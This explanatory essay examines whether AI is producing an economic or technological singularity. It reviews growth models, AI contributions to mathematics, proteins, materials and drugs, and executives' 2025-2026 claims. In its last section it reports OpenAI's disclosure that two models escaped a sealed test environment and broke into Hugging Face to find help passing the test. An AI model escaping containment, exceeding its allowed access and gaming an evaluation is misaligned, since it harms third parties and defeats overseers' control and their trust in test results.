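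Three modes provide only two jumps to learn from. If the next jump comes from the same process as the last two, the chance that its size falls between theirs is one in three, because any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Two jumps also can't establish that there will be a third.

Hanson's estimate of when the next jump will come is weaker still. By his count, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next jump overdue. If he instead used the 16 doublings of animal brain size before humans appeared, the next jump would come around 2075. He also tested the model on data that stopped in 1900. One version predicted 35-fold growth in output over the next century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry forty years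 too late.

Hanson's curves fit the data much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of under 2% against 10%. But they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so some of that improvement was to be expected. The hunting mode is based on two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, too few to show whether growth was steady or came in bursts. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. That wording seems about right as a claim that another mode will occur, but too strong as a claim about how fast growth would be.

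### Growth without a bound and output without a bound

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguished two kinds of growth singularity. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call them growth explosions:

- In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising and eventually passes any number you name, but output is finite on every date.
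- In a Type II explosion, growth accelerates so quickly that output becomes infinite on a particular date.

If growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles every twenty years, it reaches 96% a year after a century. Output would by then be billions of times as large as today. This is absurd as a forecast, but it is only a Type I explosion, because output remains finite at every date. A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity, meaning that output becomes infinite by a specific date.

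*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, summarizes the simplest case that Aghion and colleagues considered. In that case, a machine's capability follows the growth equation, so it explodes in the Type II sense only if the exponent is above 1.

Trammell and Korinek also list two milder possibilities. AI could lower growth, or permanently raise it to a new level, as the Industrial Revolution did. Hanson's next mode fits the second possibility, because an economy that doubled every month forever would grow at a constant rate. It would be neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion, although it would grow by Nordhaus's 20% in about eight days.

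### One task that resists automation

Aghion and colleagues also described what could prevent both kinds of explosion. They argued that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". This argument builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries become much more productive, the others take up a growing share of spending.

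Here is an example. Suppose that nine tenths of spending goes on work that machines do, and that this work becomes 30% more productive every year. The other tenth goes on nursing, which improves by 1% a year. People can replace some nursing with other things, but not easily. Let X be the amount of machine work and N the amount of nursing, both starting at 1. One standard formula for total output is then:

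output = 1/(0.9/X + 0.1/N)

| Year | Output | Nursing's share of spending | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 95% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 13.4 | 99.5% | 1.1% |

Machine work improves as fast in year 30 as at the start, but it has become so cheap that further improvement adds little to growth. By then nearly all spending goes on nursing, so the economy grows about as slowly as nursing does. If everyone who lost work to a machine became a nurse, output could end up as much as ten times higher, but growth would still settle at 1%.

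Growth in the example starts at 26%, which is above Nordhaus's threshold. So a bottleneck can allow a decade of very fast growth and still rule out an explosion in either technical sense. The example also depends on nursing never being automated, because the constraint would disappear if a robot learned to do it in year 20.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in American economic data. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If computers become half as expensive relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as many computers per worker, so they spend more on computers relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about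 1.4 times as many, so they spend less relative to wages.

When the elasticity is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth accelerates because information capital also helps to produce more of itself. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated this with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. This was a Type I explosion, because the growth rate rose without limit but never became infinite. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant.

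Workers do surprisingly well in the simulation. Their share of income shrinks towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are growing by 200% a year, because capital never replaces them completely. Hanson expected that if machines could do every job, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, and people would have to depend on what they owned.

The model implies several things that economists can check:

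| What an approaching singularity would look like | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
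| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | It was rising, although the share of computers themselves had fallen | Positive |
| Official figures miss fast growth, which then shows up in industries that use computers | Those industries showed no broad surge in productivity | Negative |

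Two of the six tests were positive, and Nordhaus called both only weakly positive. In the first version (Nordhaus 2015), he used a slightly different set of tests and counted two positive results out of seven. He concluded in both versions that the singularity was not near.

He extended the two positive trends to estimate dates. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Extending the trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away.

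The dates are much less certain than the test results. Nordhaus extended capital's share in a straight line, but capital grows faster and faster in his model, so his dates are probably too late if the model is right. The dates depend even more on the elasticity. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, the amount of capital per worker, adjusted for quality, has to grow nearly 8,000-fold if the elasticity is 1.25 but only 36-fold if it is 2. If the elasticity is below 1, more capital lowers capital's share, so the share never reaches 80%. The newsletter *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* says that most estimates are well below 1, which is less favorable to a singularity than Nordhaus's own reading of the evidence.

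All these estimates come from a time when machines could replace people in only some tasks, so they might be misleading. Nordhaus gives the example of an airline that goes from two pilots per plane to one, which doubles each pilot's productivity. When it goes from one to none, output per pilot has no limit. Hanson makes a similar point by comparing improving machines to a rising sea, and the work people still do better to the land. For a long time the water covers only a little more of the shore each year, but if much of the land is a flat plateau, a small further rise floods most of it at once. Measurements taken before then would be of little use in predicting the flood.

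Nordhaus replies, in effect, that the range of work keeps growing, because people invent new kinds of work while machines learn the old ones. He also thinks that to replace people fully, AI would have to "lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children, and select presidential candidates". But he concedes that superintelligent machines could take over automation itself and master new tasks faster than those tasks appear.

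### The long curve and the case for explosive growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by the economist David Roodman, fits an equation that allows faster-than-exponential growth to estimates of world output over about twelve thousand years. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process, so a plague or a burst of invention affects everything that comes after it. Earlier modellers had usually drawn one smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. In Roodman's median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He doesn't expect that to happen, but he takes it as a sign that economic growth is unstable in the long run and that steady growth may not last.

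The last fifty years don't fit such a curve well. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was already taking longer when the post was written. Roodman answers that growth has slowed before and that each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, though he accepts that this time could be different.

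The older data may be too poor to decide between Roodman's curve and Hanson's steps. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman calls the data "so bad" that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than an argument in words. He adds that anyone who draws a curve and calls the rest error can make any shape fit, even the Manhattan skyline. A proper test requires estimating in advance how large the errors are likely to be, and hardly anyone knows that for ancient output.

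Tom Davidson, who later wrote about AI research with Eth, therefore relied on economic theory as well as the historical curve. His 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She estimated about a 50% chance by 2050, and about an 80% chance by 2100, of AI that could make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual pace. Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss this forecast. In many ordinary growth models, explosive growth follows if AI can replace human workers, because money can then buy more workers and researchers, which restores the loop that Kremer described.

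This conclusion is more robust than Roodman's date because it doesn't depend on ancient population figures. It is also more limited, since it shows only that explosive growth is consistent with standard economics if machines can replace people almost everywhere, not whether or when they will.

### Ideas that take more researchers

Restoring the loop may not be enough, because research has become less productive. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Charles Jones, measured this decline in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research productivity fell eighteen-fold for chips, the figure Thorstad cites, and that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy as a whole.

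To keep growth constant, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year. Rich countries managed this for decades by sending more people to university and into laboratories, which they can't do forever, especially with low birth rates. On these figures, growth would be more likely to slow than to explode.

AI could reverse that. If machines did the research and their number doubled every two years, research effort would grow far faster than ideas got harder to find, and growth would speed up for as long as that lasted. Eth and Davidson asked whether progress in AI software could keep speeding up without ever more spending. The same question applies to the whole economy, but there people would also have to build and sell whatever the researchers came up with, which brings back the bottleneck.

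In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to estimate how much the bottleneck matters. They model an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and they base the model's numbers on the history of American automation. In the model, growth accelerates very slowly because, as in the nursing example, the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060. The result depends on future automation resembling past automation, which anyone who expects Hanson's plateau would dispute.

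### What output showed by 2026

Output growth did not yet look like a singularity. The world economy had been growing by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles its size roughly every 23 years. American labour productivity had grown by roughly 2 to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than in the 2010s but similar to the years around 2000, when computers and the internet were spreading through business.

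By Nordhaus's definition, then, the singularity hadn't come. The same figures are much weaker evidence about whether one was close. Nordhaus expected a singularity to "flash warning signals" long in advance, as capital's share of income slowly rose. Hanson expected much less warning. In an example from his first paper, a new mode begins to affect the economy in 2041, when the growth rate is only 6% higher than before. If growth had been 3%, it would rise to about 3.2%, which statisticians couldn't distinguish from an ordinary good year. Within six years of that, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

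## How far ahead machine-made designs arrive in practice, 2020 to 2026

A large design lead might not show up in national output figures, because a proof or a predicted crystal adds almost nothing to output until somebody uses it. It is more useful to look at particular discoveries and ask how much time the machine saved, and at which step.

### A century in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described what he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Millions of copies would work at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicted that biologists with such AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes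 the passage.

Amodei doesn't expect a century of progress in a week, because he thinks five things limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals age no faster when a cleverer scientist watches them.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. In particle physics, for example, theorists have plenty of ideas and few new measurements.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do.
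- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He thinks AI will gradually find ways around all of these except the last. An AI might, for instance, invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. He expects a tenfold speed-up because much of the progress in biology came from a few discoveries that clever people could have made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.

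By Amdahl's law, work can speed up tenfold only if less than a tenth of it runs at its old pace. Amodei's argument about CRISPR supports the idea that discoveries can meet this condition, but a medicine also has to go through trials.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the forecast to technology as a whole. They expect a century of progress in a decade, based mainly on the number of researchers. According to Forethought, the amount of thinking AI models can do grows more than twentyfold a year, while the human research workforce grows by a few percent.

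A simplified calculation shows why that difference matters. Suppose that human research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year for the next century, ending about 50 times as large. To fit the same work into ten years, effort would have to start at ten times today's level and grow ten times as fast, reaching about 500 times today's level by the end of the decade. If researchers duplicate each other's work so much that a hundred times the effort brings only ten times the progress, effort would have to reach 5,000 times today's level. If AI research effort grew twentyfold a year after matching that of all human researchers, it would reach 500 times today's effort in about two years and 5,000 times in less than three.

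That pace couldn't last long, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the conclusion holds even if AI doesn't improve itself, companies stop adding computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" still applies, because the calculation multiplies the number of thinkers but not the number of laboratories. If a fifth of research can't go any faster, a century of progress still takes at least twenty years.

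### Mathematics

Mathematical proofs need no experiments, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Large design leads should therefore appear first in mathematics.

In November 2025, machines' lead over human mathematicians was close to zero. OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had only found overlooked solutions online. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model had taken six hours to prove an Erdős conjecture open for more than thirty years. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, pointed out that the model had solved the easier of two versions, which he said was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem.

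Ten months later, OpenAI claimed a far harder result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. IBTimes Australia reported in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

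The problem was 90 years old, but OpenAI was at most about ten weeks ahead of two mathematicians who had also used AI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working towards it for a year and announced a stronger result on 20 November. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's agents had taken the same route, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's lead over unaided mathematicians was probably longer, but nobody knows by how much. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct. As of late November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which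 offers a million dollars for each of the problems, had not formally recognised it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claimed results include an answer to an algebra question open since the 1940s and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems computers can't solve quickly, even approximately.

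Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 with a Lean verification. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three because a sign error broke the argument in one and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The rest depend on human reviewers, who will need much longer than three hours per manuscript.

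Even if nearly all the results hold up, they show how much labour the model saved, not how far ahead of mathematicians it got. If each of the 372 groups of results would have taken one mathematician a year, the release saved 372 years of labour, but thousands of mathematicians working at the same time could have done that work in far less time. The model is far ahead only on results that mathematicians would have taken a long time to reach no matter how many of them worked on the problem.

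The Riemann hypothesis looked like such a result. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude over about six weeks. The next day, after running several independent checking programs, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

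The proof is therefore about as secure as computer checking can make it, but it has no official status yet. Before awarding a prize, the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In December, the institute hadn't decided whether its rules allow a prize for a proof so reliant on AI, and no journal had published a readable version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

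Estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to decades. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and a month before the announcement the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The proof came about 9 years before the first date and 24 before the second. But a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo became public on the day of the announcement. He had worked on it for nearly twelve years without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The draft is incomplete, though his former supervisor considers it credible. Claude saved very little time if Masullo can complete it soon, but the lead could still be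 decades if it has a gap that nobody can fill.

Alpöge also did part of the work by choosing which approaches to pursue. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed an expert's guidance. The proof therefore can't show how far ahead Claude would have been on its own.

People still have to understand the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that "we just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). By the end of November, one team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), so people may understand it sooner than the first version suggested. The mathematician Kit Yates expects no new technology to follow immediately,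 and compares the proof to understanding the atom before nuclear power (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Even a lead of decades in pure mathematics may therefore do little to make new technology arrive sooner.

### Proteins and enzymes

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape can take a laboratory months or years. In a 2020 contest, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet made public. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, came close to the accuracy of experiments for about two thirds of the proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for some 200 million proteins. Laboratories were then adding roughly 14,000 measured shapes a year to the public archive, so they would have needed about 14,000 years to match that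 total.

That figure isn't a sensible measure of the design lead. Many of those proteins are close relatives, so nobody would have measured them all, and the predictions are not all reliable. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that some differed substantially even where the program reported high confidence. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. A biologist who needs one particular shape can save a year or more, but she then has to find out what the protein does in a living cell, and that experiment takes as long as before.

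Anthropic's enzyme claim of September 2026 is harder to assess. Reuters reported the company's claim that Claude had helped to discover a novel system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude began with the results of four years of laboratory work, and any time it saved came at the end of the project. The claim that Claude "helped to discover" the system could still be accurate, but its lead would be much smaller than if it had made the discovery from scratch.

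### Crystals on paper and crystals in the furnace

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". DeepMind credited earlier computational methods with finding about 28,000 stable materials in a decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take about 786 years, which is probably where the figure comes from.

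GNoME generates candidate crystals by swapping some of the elements in known ones or trying new arrangements of atoms. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, density functional theory calculations check the promising ones, and the results are used to train the network further. The researchers called a crystal stable if no mixture of competing compounds would have lower energy, and about 380,000 of the predictions passed the strictest version of this test. But the calculations apply at absolute zero, and they don't show how to make a crystal or whether it would be useful.

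In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some were minor variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for most uses.

Making the crystals is slower. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) built the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and use X-rays to identify what comes out. Software chooses the recipes and changes them when they fail. The team reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they believed no one had made any of them before.

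Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, concluded in a 2024 analysis that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software's analysis of the X-ray patterns was often wrong. The predicted structures also gave each kind of atom its own fixed place in the crystal, but in real crystals similar atoms often share places at random. The chemists thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. The Berkeley team accepted that people could have analysed the samples better, but maintained that it had shown a laboratory could run itself.

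The same difficulty soon reappeared. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a program that proposes crystals with requested properties. To test it, they made one crystal it had designed to resist compression, and the measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was a disordered material that other chemists had reported in 1972, which would make the design lead minus 53 years. He also argued that a version of the compound was in the program's training data.

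In another Microsoft project, with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, computers cut 32 million candidate battery materials down to 18 in about 80 hours. The team then made and tested one, which conducts electric charge in a battery and uses less lithium than the usual materials. The whole project took about nine months, so the screening took little more than 1% of the time. Nine months is fast for battery research, but a material that works in a test cell still has to last for years and be cheap to manufacture.

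### A drug that took 18 months to design

The best-documented case in medicine is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and generate molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules before choosing one.

| Stage | Approximate dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | 2019 to early 2021 | 18 months |
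| Preparing and running the first safety trials in people | early 2021 to early 2023 | 2 years |
| First trial in patients, up to its first results | 2023 to late 2024 | 1.5 years |
| Larger trials and approval | after 2024 | usually several years |

Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in patients, in which 71 people in China took a placebo or one of three doses for twelve weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects occurred in 71% of patients on placebo and between 72% and 83% of those on the drug. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

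That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap. The interval was 11 to 186 millilitres on the highest dose and −116 to 76 on placebo. A larger and longer trial is needed to find out whether the drug works.

Companies often take three to five years to complete the steps that Insilico finished in 18 months, so AI perhaps saved two or three years. That is a smaller share of the whole schedule. If a drug normally needs four years of design and eight of testing, cutting the design to 18 months reduces the total from 12 years to 9.5. Even if design were instant, testing would still take eight years. The trial gave patients only twelve weeks of treatment but took about a year and a half, because the researchers also had to find patients, follow them up and analyse the data.

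About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so AI could save more if its drugs failed less often. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first stage of trials, which mostly tests safety, compared with a historical rate of about half. About 40% passed the second stage, which usually gives the first real evidence that a drug works, and that rate was much the same as for other drugs. The sample was small, but it suggests that AI had got better at designing safe molecules without getting better at predicting which ones would work.

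Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Covid vaccines show how quickly testing can go. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it eleven months later. Testing therefore took well over a hundred times as long as the final design, even with more money and more infections than most trials can count on. The design itself drew on years of earlier research on related viruses.

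### When people have to use the design

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the slowest steps come later still. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which also changed almost everything but took decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps: inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them and reorganizing work around them. They expect the last two to go only as fast as people and institutions can change, especially where a mistake could kill someone.

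Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that chatbots had spread much faster than earlier technologies, and that many doctors and lawyers were using them without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. Mathematicians seem to fit this pattern, since about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution by November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. AI companies could also use AI to build better AI even if everyone else adopted it slowly.

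These arguments are partly about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with when a design changes people's lives, not when it first exists. If machines produced ten years' worth of designs every year and people put two years' worth to use, the backlog would grow by eight years' worth every year, and both sides could claim to be right. The normal-technology view is strongest for drugs and batteries, which somebody has to make, approve and trust, and weakest for software, which a company can install in an afternoon.

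### Whether the lead is growing

By late 2026, machines saved a lot of time where they could easily check their own work, as in formal mathematics, or learn from a huge archive of measurements, as with protein shapes. They saved less time when someone had to make what they had designed, and almost none when the remaining step was to wait and see what happened to patients.

Mathematics is the only one of these fields with good evidence that the lead is growing. In a single year, AI went from finding forgotten solutions online to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. The problems differ too much for anyone to calculate a rate, and part of the change came from OpenAI putting millions of dollars' worth of computing into its September effort. In materials, the claimed leads were already enormous in 2023, and later work has mainly shown that they meant little.

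For the lead to keep increasing through its own effects, the designs would also have to make the designer faster. Proofs about prime numbers, protein shapes and lung drugs don't obviously do that. A clearer example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to run one frequent calculation in the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself relies on Gemini models, so its design sped up the making of its own successors.

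## Claims that the singularity has begun, 2025 and 2026

A 1% saving in training time is far less than the intelligence explosion Good described, but in 2025 Sam Altman was already treating small gains like this as an early stage of the singularity. Over the next year and a half, he and several other technology executives said that the singularity had begun. They meant different things by it, and all had a business interest in the subject.

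Silicon Valley was already "obsessing" over the singularity in 2023, according to Axios' *The singularity is here, again*, which warned that the loudest people there have a habit of making extreme predictions. Despite the headline, the believers it described mostly thought of the singularity as a future point at which AI would start improving itself and become more powerful than humankind.

### Altman's smooth curve

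In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He said it was about either the idea that we live in a simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. It was partly a joke, and he offered no evidence. But his wording implies that the singularity is a single moment with a before and an after, as it was for Vinge.

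Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) took a definite position: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that superintelligence was close and that life so far was much less weird than one would expect. His evidence was mostly informal, such as scientists' reports that AI had made them two or three times as productive. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but accepted that it wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

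In the essay, Altman describes one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, along which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". This view is much closer to Kurzweil's than to Vinge's. If an event horizon is a limit on prediction, Altman can't have thought we were past it, because he forecast systems with novel insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He may have meant a point of no return, but his evidence doesn't support that stronger claim, and OpenAI announced a slowdown in its AI development in August 2026.

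The essay was also good publicity. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) called it a classic case of Altman hyping human-level AI while playing down its arrival, and noted that his essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that people on social media argued heatedly over the claim.

### Inside the singularity

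In January 2026 Musk said that "we have entered the singularity". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, also quotes Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, who said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Hassabis could mean that progress is already rapid without claiming that superintelligence exists, and the metaphor doesn't indicate how far off the singularity itself is. Google also sells AI, though Hassabis's wording was milder than his competitors'.

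Altman no longer hedged in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He called it the moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself, but he does not define the term in the remarks included in the article. Altman expected the result to be "awesome for the world" and called the futures that some other companies describe "quite terrifying". He was both describing the state of AI and presenting OpenAI as the optimistic choice.

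Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that listed recent advances, including a break-in that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. OpenAI said two of its models had got out of a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, rejected the break-in as proof of a singularity in an interview for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that escaping control would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI acted independently in the incident, but it does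 little to rebut Altman's essay, in which people stay in charge while the singularity gets under way.

Riemer and Peter (2026) replied to Altman in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They pointed out that a language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. A smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and people to start it. They also denied that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

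Fixed settings prevent a machine from getting smarter while it runs, but Good's argument does not depend on a machine doing so. His machines design their successors, and a training run is how a successor gets made. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they say that people still start and direct each round. Anthropic had said much the same in June, writing "We are not there yet" about AI that builds its own successor.

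The break-in, which some people called a marketing stunt, would be a strange one because it made OpenAI look unable to secure its own tests. Riemer and Peter more plausibly complain that talk of an agent "going rogue" makes the technology sound impressive and excuses the engineers who left a security gap. Altman's podcast remark is easier to see as marketing. Even so, a motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for better evidence, not proof that the claim is false.

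### Stripe's first of January

In February 2026, Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, said that the current quarter might be "the first quarter of the singularity", according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026). In August, Stripe (2026) told its investors in a letter, "We decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity."

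Stripe called the word "fuzzy" and used it to mean "a large inflection in long-run trends". The letter's example was a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. This definition doesn't require a superhuman mind or a machine that improves itself. It also conflicts with Altman's picture of a smooth exponential, which has no bend that anyone could date to New Year's Day.

The company gave these figures for 2026, some in the letter and some to Kahn:

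- Incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies in Delaware, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups were 50% higher than a year earlier, the largest jump it had seen.
- The median business that joined in 2026 was making 50% more revenue than the 2025 group had made at the same stage.
- Stripe's own net revenue for the first half of the year rose 41%.

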